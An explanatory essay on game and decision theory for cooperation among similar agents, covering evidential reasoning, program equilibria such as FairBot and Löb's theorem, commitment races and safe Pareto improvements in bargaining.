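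(1 − r) × u(z, x) + r × u(z, z).

Residents with k = r already choose the x that maximizes this quantity, so newcomers who behave differently do worse. If people meet at random, r is 0 and selfishness survives. In the first prisoner's dilemma, evolution favors cooperators only if r is above ½.

The result assumes a very large population whose members meet in pairs to play a symmetric game. Payoffs and preferences must vary continuously with the players' strategies, and the available strategies must form a continuous range, such as all probabilities of cooperating. Players cannot see each other's preferences and do not choose whom they meet.

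The last two assumptions matter a great deal. Alger describes two people fishing in one lake who can see each other's preferences. If both are selfish, each gets 16. A spiteful person, who also wants the other to do badly, fishes more. The selfish person then fishes less, and the spiteful one gets 16.02, so selfishness does not survive even when people meet at random. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) reports that when people can choose their partners, the types that prevail are those that seek the highest joint payoff with their own kind.

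To get the highest joint payoff, the two robots would have to go to different bays, but they would still need a way to decide which of them goes left. *Homo moralis* considers what would happen if both used the same strategy, so without labels she tosses a coin at every value of k.

Both k and b are hard to apply to asymmetric games, because the two players may not have the same acts to choose from. If chance assigns the roles, the players can treat a strategy as a policy for both roles and evaluate it before they learn which role they have. In the dilemma of the guard and the inmate, cooperating in both roles is then an equilibrium if b or k is at least ⅓. If the roles are fixed from the start, "the same switch" has no obvious meaning, just as "the same change" had none for Ada and Ben.

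### Agents that predict themselves

In a similarity equilibrium, the agents' value of b is given. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes agents that infer from their own beliefs how other agents' choices relate to theirs. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment, including the other agents, but not about its own behavior. An embedded Bayesian agent has hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which specifies how the agent behaves as well as everything else. It therefore predicts its own actions along with everyone else's, and its actions are evidence about which universe it is in.

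Suppose such an agent faces the first prisoner's dilemma. It assigns a probability of 40% to universes in which both players cooperate, 40% to universes in which both defect, and 10% to each of the two ways their choices could differ. If it cooperates, the other player is 80% likely to cooperate, and if it defects, the other is 80% likely to defect. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so it cooperates. If it still thought each player equally likely to cooperate or defect, but regarded the two choices as unrelated, cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2, so it would defect.

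Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's policy would reduce uncertainty about the rest of the universe. In this example it is 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit if the two players were certain to match and 0 if their choices were unrelated. An agent whose prior beliefs don't link its policy to the rest of the universe acts just like an ordinary Bayesian agent, so whether the reasoning holds depends on the prior.

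They expect a link because agents often have a common origin, as when several AI systems come from one base model, and because agents with similar problems often arrive at similar solutions. They also argue that a universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which the agents run different programs, and they prove that a prior favoring simple universes always links the agent to its environment to some extent. This is a good argument for some link, but cooperation requires a strong one. With beliefs as symmetrical as those above, the agent cooperates only if it thinks the two choices are more than 75% likely to match.

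Experience makes an agent's predictions accurate if the agent gives the true universe some probability from the start. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains other agents who are predicting this one. Meulemans and colleagues construct idealized agents that meet it. But experience corrects only beliefs about things that happen. If two agents always cooperate, they never see what one does when the other defects, so they never test the belief that makes cooperation worthwhile.

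The agent is uncertain which policy it is running, so it does not have to suppose a mathematical impossibility, as it would under functional decision theory. But it must stay at least slightly uncertain, because an agent that was sure it would cooperate could not work out what to expect if it defected.

### Correlation is not influence

Embedded agents choose by evidential decision theory (EDT). Meulemans and colleagues say that in each universe the players act independently, and that the dependence between their choices is informational, not causal. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) will reply that the agent should ignore this dependence because it is not causal.

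The objection applies equally when b is 0.6 and when it is 0.99. Greater similarity does not bring the two theories closer, because someone who follows CDT considers the other player's matching switch only if her own switch would cause it. Kundu and colleagues accept that she would defect whatever the value of b. They propose similarity equilibrium mainly as a description of how language models reason, and leave open whether ideally rational agents would reason that way.

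The objection does not apply to *Homo moralis*. She can follow CDT and still cooperate, because she values u(x, x) rather than treating it as a prediction. However, the argument then no longer applies to players who care only about their own payoffs.

### How could an agent know b?

Even people who accept EDT need some way to estimate b. Kundu and colleagues gave five language models 150 questions from each of four tests, which covered moral choices, personality, decision theory and expert knowledge. They then counted how often the models' answers agreed. Agreement was mostly between 62% and 99%, but much lower on expert knowledge. The models also read each other's answers and explanations, then rated their similarity to one another. These ratings depended more on which model was rating than on the test or the model being rated.

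None of these scores is b. Two agents who have always defected agree perfectly, but their record is no evidence that if one began to cooperate, the other would too. A more informative test would be to vary the payoffs or the wording of a problem and see whether the two agents change their answers together.

"Similar" is also ambiguous. When Kundu and colleagues first told models that they were some percentage similar to their opponent, the models understood this in at least three ways: as a general resemblance, as a correlation between answers, or as the chance that both were drawing from the same distribution. The interpretation affects what an agent should do. If the percentage is the chance that the other player switches its choice when the agent does, and otherwise carries on as before, the threshold for cooperating in the first prisoner's dilemma is 50%. If it is the chance that the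 other player makes the same choice as the agent, and otherwise makes the opposite one, the threshold is 75%.

Thinking about b can also change it. Like Buresh in Hofstadter's game, an agent may take a further step in its reasoning without predicting that the others will take it too. Suppose there is a 5% chance at each step that the other agent doesn't take the same one. After fourteen steps, the chance that they are still reasoning alike is below one half, which is too low for cooperation in the first prisoner's dilemma.

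The agent can reply that if the other has the same information and also stops to think about b, then thinking about b is part of what they have in common. This reply works for copies of one program with the same inputs. For agents who are merely similar, whether it works depends on why one of them is thinking of switching. Two agents may be very likely to respond alike to the argument that defecting dominates cooperating, because the argument is well known and both will have considered it. But if one of them thinks of an unusual reason to defect, the other has probably not thought of it. For that switch, b is close to 0 however alike they are in general, and the similarity test then favors defecting.

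## Policies that depend on the other agent's policy

Similarity gives selfish players a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only if they accept that one player's choice can be evidence of the other's. An agent who can find out what policy the other player follows doesn't need that assumption. Suppose she cooperates only with players whose policy is to cooperate with her. Anyone who switches to defecting loses her cooperation, so they gain nothing by switching.

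### Constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier defended a policy of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximizer chooses whatever is best for her given what she expects the others to do, so she defects in the prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer does her part in the plan the players would have agreed on if they could have made a binding bargain, provided she expects the others to do theirs. She therefore cooperates with other constrained maximizers and defects against everybody else. Like Regan's procedure for finding cooperators, this policy requires her to judge what kind of agent she is facing.

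Gauthier asks which disposition a rational person would choose, taking other people's dispositions as fixed. This is the stability test applied to dispositions instead of acts. Sugden points out that constrained maximization is the rational choice only if people are "translucent" (others can read their dispositions accurately enough) and enough of them are constrained maximizers.

We can work out the condition for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let r be the probability of meeting a constrained maximizer. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one with probability q. In all other cases, both players defect and get 1. A constrained maximizer gains a point when she recognizes one of her own kind and loses a point when she is fooled, so she expects

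1 + rp − (1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximizer gains two points whenever he fools someone, so he expects 1 + 2rq. Constrained maximization is therefore better if

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, they must recognize each other more than twice as often as they are fooled. The ratio must be above 3 if half the population are constrained maximizers, and above 11 if only a tenth are. Universal straightforward maximization is stable however well people read each other, because a lone constrained maximizer has nobody to cooperate with.

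One objection, much like MacAskill's to functional decision theory, is that a disposition can be worth having even if the acts it leads to are irrational. A constrained maximizer who knows that the other player has already cooperated could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Gauthier defends her cooperation by saying that she has the disposition a rational person would choose. But according to Sugden, Gauthier meant this choice only as a "heuristic device", so he can't reply that she bound herself earlier and can no longer defect.

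The other objection is that an agent does best by looking like a constrained maximizer and then defecting. If straightforward maximizers become perfect mimics, q equals p and the condition fails for every r. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early prisoner's dilemma tournament between computer programs, many of which checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. He thinks the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

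Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues prove a general version of this objection in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Suppose each player can always switch to a policy that her opponent cannot distinguish from her current one but that chooses any act she likes. Then, if nobody randomizes, stable policies can produce only the ordinary Nash equilibria of the game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an agent on sample cases does not solve the problem if the agent can tell a test from the real interaction. In their experiments, letting programs learn more about each other increased how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged when successful programs spread.

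### Programs that read each other

Mimicry is harder if each agent is a computer program that can read the other's source code. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described the mirror strategy, in which a program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The program can reconstruct its own text using a standard programming technique, so it doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself.

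Tennenholtz (2004) turned the idea into a general theory in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other programs and outputs an act or a lottery over acts. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both submit the mirror strategy get 2 each. If one of them switches to any other program, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1.

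The mirror strategy therefore passes the tests of consistency, stability and collective success. No policy passes all three in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Two people who follow causal decision theory could submit the mirror strategy, because each person's choice of program causally affects what the other program does. Oesterheld notes that the programs are not rational agents, since they only execute their code. But the people who submit them can be rational agents, and they have no further choice to make once the programs are running.

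The equilibrium is fragile. If one programmer types an extra space, the texts differ and both programs defect. They also defect if the programmers word the same rule differently, as when one writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect; otherwise cooperate". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could list other acceptable texts, but she would have to identify them all herself.

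### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It could run the other program and copy its choice, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

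It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. If both find proofs, both cooperate and the proofs are correct. If neither finds a proof, both defect, and it seems there was nothing to find. Vladimir Slepnev, who also wrote the post on updateless decision theory in common-interest games, showed that they cooperate. His argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For a statement S, consider the claim

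if S is provable, then S is true.

By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only if they also prove S. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that when S is a contradiction, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Now let S be "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose S is provable. Then it is provable that the first FairBot cooperates, and provable that the second one does.
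2. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, so both cooperate.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. This follows from the two programs' code, and the axioms are strong enough to prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they are looking for, and cooperate.

Löb's theorem may seem to create a proof out of nothing. The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence L: "If L is provable, then S."

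1. Suppose L is provable. It is then also provable that L is provable, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Together, these give a proof of S.
2. So if L is provable, S is provable. We are assuming that the axioms prove that S is true if it is provable, so if L is provable, S is true.
3. That is exactly what L says, so we have just proved L.
4. So L is provable, and S follows from step 2.

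Neither FairBot has to run the other, so they do not wait on each other forever. Each searches through possible proofs, which include a finite proof that both cooperate. A real program must stop searching at some point, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that two FairBots that limit their search to proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if that limit is high enough. If the limit is too low for them to complete any proof, they defect.

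The outcome also depends on what the programs try to prove. Consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. By the same theorem, two copies of it each prove that the other defects, so both defect, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question about what happens when this program meets FairBot and both have the same limit on proof length. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, each program becomes the other, and in their proof system every proof becomes another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite acts. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect while the other program cooperates and gets 0.

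FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, getting 2 when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake. They point out that a cold virus could be said to "cooperate" with its host by not mutating into something worse, but nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting her friends. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. They prove that a program of this general type can do both only if it looks at how its opponent treats third parties.

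Exploiting unconditional cooperators can also help keep cooperation stable. In a population of FairBots, an unconditional cooperator does as well as everyone else, so such programs could spread by chance until defectors could profit from them. Among PrudentBots, an unconditional cooperator gets 0 because PrudentBots defect against it.

### Agents that prove too much about themselves

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to a bad choice. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent that can take either 5 or 10. For each option, the agent looks for a proof that "if I take this, I will get that much", then takes the option with the higher proven amount. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent can prove that it won't take the 10, it can also prove "if I take the 10, I will get 0".

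1. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the 5.
2. Then it is provable that the agent does not take the 10, and so that if it takes the 10, it gets 0.
3. If the agent finds that proof before it finds the proof that taking the 10 yields 10, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
4. So if it is provable that the agent takes the 5, it takes the 5. By Löb's theorem, this is provable, and the agent takes the 5.

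This argument works only if the agent knows enough about the order in which it searches for proofs. To remedy this, Vladimir Nesov proposed that before comparing its options, the agent check whether it can prove that it won't take one of them, and if it can, immediately take that option. Any such proof would have a false conclusion, so if the axioms prove only truths, the agent will never find one.

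Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". Benson-Tilsen proves that, for simple agents that know their search order, the only order that guarantees the best choice has the same effect as Nesov's rule. He still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself and might not keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code.

The difficulty resembles Schwarz's objection that functional decision theory requires an agent to suppose that a function returns something it does not return. FairBot avoids the difficulty by following a fixed rule about what to do if it finds a proof, so it never has to consider what would happen if it chose differently.

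### Running the other program

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program as complicated as a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) therefore returns to running the other program, but ensures that the process ends. Its ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, FairBot runs the other program to see how it acts against FairBot, and copies that action.

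When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. But each run has a probability ε of ending the chain, so there are (1 − ε)/ε simulated runs on average, or 19 if ε is 5%. The last run in the chain cooperates and each earlier run copies the choice of the one after it, so both players always cooperate.

To see why this is stable, suppose that the other program cooperates with probability c. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 the other program gets an average of

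1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

If ε is below ½, this is highest when c is 1, so the best reply is to cooperate. A program that always defects gets only 1 + 2ε. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

| Program | Payoff against a copy | Against FairBot | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
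|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror strategy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 − ε |
| Cooperate unless there is proof of defection | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded version cooperates with programs that always cooperate. Oesterheld is not sure that this is a flaw when a strategic opponent wrote such a program. The opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A program that exploited the first would then lose the cooperation of the second.

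Fair programs with different designs can often cooperate. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. The ε-grounded program cooperates whenever FairBot does, whether it copies FairBot's move or cooperates outright. So if the ε-grounded program provably cooperates, FairBot cooperates in response, and the ε-grounded program does too. By Löb's theorem, both programs cooperate. A slightly modified PrudentBot also cooperates with both.

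The modification is necessary because the ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates with a program that always defects. If PrudentBot required certain defection against that program, it would not cooperate with the ε-grounded program. None of these programs can cooperate with the mirror strategy, which defects against every program whose text differs from its own. Barasz and colleagues add that any program of FairBot's general type that defects against unconditional defectors fails to cooperate with some slower-reasoning variant of FairBot.

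### Simulating more than one opponent

With three players, a program that simulated both of the others would start two new runs at each step, and for small ε the runs could multiply without end. It could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but then it might lack the information to punish the right player. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates this with a game that we can describe as two players and a referee. Each of the two players can cooperate, which gives all three people 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. The referee can do nothing or transfer 3 points from one player to the other.

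If both players cooperate and the referee does nothing, everybody gets 6. A player who defects alone gets 11, or 8 if the referee takes 3 points from her. She regrets defecting only if the other player defects as well, which leaves her with 5. But if the referee's program simulates only one player and he defects, the simulation doesn't show whether he defected unprovoked or was punishing the other player.

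Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. The list determines how many imaginary rounds have already taken place. Each program simulates all the programs in each of those rounds by running them on the same list with some numbers removed from the start. The programs therefore all reconstruct the same history, including who defected first. No program can determine whether it is in an imaginary round or the real one.

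With a shared list, these programs can make any outcome stable if it gives each player more than the others could hold her to by punishing her. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. Oesterheld explains in the AXRP interview that a player can use private random numbers to defect rarely. One opponent's simulation may then show her defecting while another's shows her cooperating, so they fail to punish her together. Cooperation is still possible in the referee's game, because the amount each person's act adds to anyone's payoff doesn't depend on what the others do. It is not known which outcomes are possible in general.

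### Too many stable outcomes

Programs that respond to one another's text can make cooperation stable, but they can also make many other outcomes stable. Tennenholtz proves that players can follow any combination of independent strategies in a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least her "threat point", the most she can secure when all the others try to hold her payoff down. Each player submits the same program, which plays her part in the chosen combination if all the texts match and punishes anyone whose text differs.

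In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat point is 1. If one player cooperates with probability x and the other with probability y, they get 1 + 2y − x and 1 + 2x − y. So any pair of probabilities can be stable as long as neither is more than twice the other. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, the first gets 1.2 and the second gets 2.4. The first has no reason to submit a different program, because she would get at most 1. Mutual defection also remains stable, since a program that always defects is a best reply to another that does the same.

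Oesterheld has mixed feelings about results like Tennenholtz's, which game theorists often welcome. Many of the stable outcomes are bad, and the more there are, the less likely it is that players who write their programs separately will aim for the same one. He suggests that there might be fewer equilibria if the programs had less information about each other, such as a single similarity score. Gauthier relied on a theory of rational bargaining to pick out one outcome, but Sugden notes that several plans might fit its recommendation.

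Reading each other's code also does not let exact copies take different roles. The two robots at the charging bays could both follow the rule that the one whose code comes first alphabetically goes left, but this works only if their code differs. Tennenholtz's programs can take different roles because each also receives a number that identifies its player.

In Chicken, each driver's threat point is 1, so mutual yielding can be stable, but so can either outcome in which one driver dares and the other yields. If each driver submits a text-comparing program designed for the outcome she likes best, the texts will not match. Both programs will then dare, and the drivers will crash.

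## Commitment policies among agents with conflicting interests

Programs that read each other's code can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and need only a safeguard against cheating. In Chicken, each driver prefers the stable outcome in which the other swerves. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls the prisoner's dilemma a collective action problem and Chicken a bargaining problem, and argues that solving one doesn't necessarily solve the other.

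Suppose a driver in Chicken commits herself to daring by throwing her steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. If he responds to what he sees, he will yield, so she gets 4, the highest payoff in the game, and he gets 1. But if both drivers throw out their wheels, each expecting the other to yield, both get 0.

| How the drivers choose | Payoffs | Could either gain by changing alone? |
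|---|---|---|
| One visibly commits to daring, the other responds | 4 and 1 | No |
| Both commit to daring | 0 each | Yes, by yielding |
| Each tosses her own coin | 2 each on average | No |
| Both yield | 3 each | Yes, by daring |
| One shared coin decides who dares | 2.5 each on average | No |

The shared coin flip is stable because the driver assigned to yield would crash by daring, and the driver assigned to dare would lose a point by yielding. But the drivers must agree to use the coin before either commits to anything else.

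Commitment can also leave a whole population worse off. Suppose that drivers meet at random and a share c of them have visibly committed to daring. The rest yield to committed drivers and toss separate coins when they meet each other. A committed driver then averages 4(1 − c) and an uncommitted one averages 2 − c, so committing does better until c reaches two thirds. If drivers keep switching to whichever policy is doing better, everyone ends up averaging 1.33, compared with 2 if nobody had been able to commit.

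### Two agents who both refuse to respond

An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses her policy based on her prior and keeps to it whatever she learns about the other player. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that this lets her bully agents who respond to what they learn. In effect, she decides before they do. But when two UDT agents meet, neither chose her policy in response to the other's, so they in effect decide simultaneously, even if one acts years later.

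Each must then rely on her prior. If she thinks the other will yield with probability p, she expects 4p from daring and 1 + 2p from yielding, so she dares if p is above ½. As DiGiovanni notes, nothing guarantees that two updateless agents have the same prior. If each is 60% confident that the other will yield, each expects 2.4 from daring and 2.2 from yielding, so both dare and get 0. Exact copies who know they are copies can avoid this by both yielding.

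Demski argues that the difficulty is fundamental. UDT coordinates an agent with herself, and she can reasonably be assumed to have one prior for all the situations she might face, but separate agents have no common prior to start from. He compares them to people who choose moral principles behind a "veil of ignorance", setting aside what they know about their own position. They can agree only if they are all behind the same veil, but people who have set aside their knowledge can't tell which veil the others are behind. In practice, people have similar beliefs largely because they have learned from the same world.

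Players also usually need to learn in order to predict each other. Most accounts of how they reach an equilibrium rely on repeated play, which may be only imagined. Demski suggests that even FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will, works like a player in an imagined repeated game who cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. However, repeated games have many equilibria, some of them very bad, so players who imagine repetition still do not know which one to expect.

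Thinking is a kind of learning, because working out the consequences of what one knows changes one's beliefs. An agent who wants her policy to come before everyone else's must therefore choose it before she has thought much, even though choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing one act. Demski calls the contest between two such agents "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

In the discussion of his post, one commenter proposed a program that tries to prove what its opponent will do in Chicken and yields if the opponent is going to dare. Another replied that a human should dare against it, even if the program had vastly more computing power than she did. The program would lose because it would correctly predict her choice and yield.

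### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the same pressure among agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how a situation arose. Such agents threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore gains by committing before the others do. An agent is "first" if the others learn of her commitment before they make their own and she has not yet learned of theirs, regardless of who committed earlier by the clock.

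Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee the crash and make better commitments. He replies that they would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each has a reason to commit sooner, so they may bind themselves while they still understand the situation badly. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people can seldom bind themselves for life, while an AI system might do so by altering its code. He is not certain that the problem is a big one.

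Free information can hurt a player in Chicken, although in most decisions it can't, because one can ignore it. A driver who finds out what the other has done and responds is sure of a payoff of at least 1, but anyone who knows this about her can commit to daring and hold her to 1. If she refuses to find out, nobody can exploit her in this way, but she may crash. Looking first and then deciding whether to use what she saw doesn't avoid the problem. If her decision depends on what she saw, the other driver can exploit that, and if it doesn't, she gained nothing by looking. She may be able to learn about many subjects safely, but she has to judge which ones are safe before she knows what she will find.

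Good predictions don't help if they arrive too late. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

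### When both sides want to be fair

Perhaps sensible agents would demand only a fair share, and be more likely to refuse an offer the more unfair it was. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy and argues that it solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or the others choose their policies in response to it.

Agents who accept the same decision theory may still adopt different bargaining policies. Two agents who accept a logical decision theory, such as functional decision theory, may model a bargain differently, notice different evidence about each other or use different shortcuts. The best bargaining method also depends on the other party, so agents with different histories may have good reasons to use different methods. One agent's decision to bargain fairly may therefore imply very little about whether the other will do the same.

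She also can't count on the other agent to respond to her policy. She has decided not to adjust her demand to his because she doesn't want him to exploit her, and he may have decided the same. DiGiovanni still expects extreme demands to be uncommon, since more agents will accept fair ones, but he argues that an agent with unusual values or beliefs might think the risk worth taking.

Agents who both aim for a symmetric division might not agree on which one, though he assumes for the sake of argument that they will. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have committed themselves to punishing bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives. They meet years later and end up at war.

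Under the Nash bargaining solution, which is different from a Nash equilibrium, players choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they choose the efficient division that gives each player the same fraction of that player's largest possible gain.

Suppose two farmers, Cara and Dev, must divide 100 hours of water from a canal, which stays shut unless they agree. Every hour is worth 1 to Cara. An hour is also worth 1 to Dev, but his fields can use only 50. If Dev gets x hours, the product of their gains is x(100 − x), which rises until x reaches 50, so Nash's rule gives them 50 hours each. The most that Cara could hope for is 100 and the most that Dev could hope for is 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires

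(100 − x)/100 = x/50,

which gives Cara 66⅔ hours and Dev 33⅓.

If Cara has committed to refusing anything under 66⅔ hours and Dev to refusing anything under 50, they need 116⅔ hours between them, so the canal stays shut and both get nothing.

Neither rule is obviously unreasonable. If Dev could use all 100 hours, both rules would give each farmer 50. The limit on what he can use doesn't change the result under Nash's rule, since it affects only divisions that the rule would not have selected anyway, but it does under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because it halves the best result he could hope for. Cara and Dev could therefore agree about every symmetric bargain they met and not discover that they disagree until they bargain over the canal.

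### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

*Ultimatum game*, a page on logical decision theory, discusses a bargain in which a proposer offers a responder part of $10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. If each player does what she would have wanted to commit to beforehand, this can lead to what the page calls "precommitment warfare", in which neither has an obvious way to commit first. Nobody had derived a formal solution, but Yudkowsky suggested an informal one.

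Suppose the responder thinks F dollars would be fair. If the proposer offers a smaller amount, x, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below

(10 − F)/(10 − x).

If a responder thinks her fair share of $10 is F dollars, Yudkowsky's rule has her accept lower offers just rarely enough that the proposer averages slightly less than the 10 − F dollars he would have got from a fair offer. He therefore gains nothing by being unfair. For example, a responder who thinks $5 is fair would accept $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer would average $4.98 and the responder $3.32. If she instead refused every offer below $5, they would both get nothing when a proposer honestly thought $4.99 was fair and offered that. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they would almost always make the deal.

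At the canal, Dev could accept Cara's offer of 33⅓ hours slightly less than 75% of the time. Cara would then average just under 50 hours and Dev just under 25, so they would lose about a quarter of the water to their disagreement instead of all of it.

The rule works in Chicken too. A driver who thinks the shared coin's average of 2.5 is fair could yield to a committed driver slightly less than 62.5% of the time, so that the committed driver averages slightly less than 2.5. The responding driver would then average only about 0.62, whereas always yielding would give her 1. She has a reason to accept that loss only if her policy discourages others from committing.

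A commitment policy works only if the other side foresees it and responds to it. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin thinks that intelligent agents who follow logical decision theories will do so, and will therefore avoid commitment races. He repeated the claim in 2026 in a discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. DiGiovanni replied that a threat that is foolish against this policy may have looked sensible to someone who expected a different one. A CLR researcher had earlier objected to Samin's post on related grounds, arguing that a threatener has the same incentive to ignore the target's policy as the target has to ignore the threat.

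These objections show that the rule can't guarantee peace. But it does less damage than refusing every unfair offer and is harder to exploit than accepting them all.

The rule also works only if the offer is final. In another exchange about Samin's post, someone suggested that a responder who rejects an unfair first offer should then accept only fair ones. The proposer could then open by keeping $9 of the $10. If the responder accepted that offer half the time and took an even split the other half, the proposer would average $7. Samin's discussion suggests rejecting early offers, explaining the policy and applying it only to the last offer. That is hard if new information might give the other side an honest reason to reopen negotiations.

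### Conditional commitments

The two AIs that each demand 60% could instead each commit to that demand unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni doubts that this is enough. If one AI knows the other will back down, it has a reason to demand more and refuse to back down itself. The other can foresee this and may prefer an unconditional commitment for the same reason.

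*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. The assistants are programs that can read each other's code, and the meeting takes place only if both choose the same slot.

| What the assistants choose | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
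| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

A flexible program for the second person would choose Slot 2 unless the other program's code was simply "always Slot 1", in which case it would choose Slot 1. Suppose the first person thinks the second will submit this program with probability q and will otherwise submit "always Slot 2". Her expected payoff is 3q from "always Slot 1" and 1 from "always Slot 2", so she should insist on Slot 1 if q is above one third. If the second person thinks she is similarly likely to submit a flexible program, he will insist on Slot 2 for the same reason, and they will not meet.

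### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a step to such programs. A renegotiation program begins with a default policy, such as insisting on Slot 1. If the other program can also renegotiate and their defaults clash, each proposes an outcome that is better than the clash for one person and no worse for the other. In the meeting example, they could both switch to Slot 3. If their proposals don't match, both programs carry out their defaults.

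Adding this step is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to everyone's policies that leaves nobody worse off, whatever the original policies were, and sometimes leaves somebody better off. Cara and Dev could benefit from one without agreeing on what is fair. But they might still disagree about which improvement to adopt, since some would favor Cara and others Dev.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program name a set of acceptable fallback outcomes, which may depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule selects an efficient outcome from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. They prove that, under certain assumptions, players can expect to lose nothing by using programs that together guarantee each player at least her lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In both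 the meeting example and Chicken, this minimum is 1, the payoff for giving in completely.

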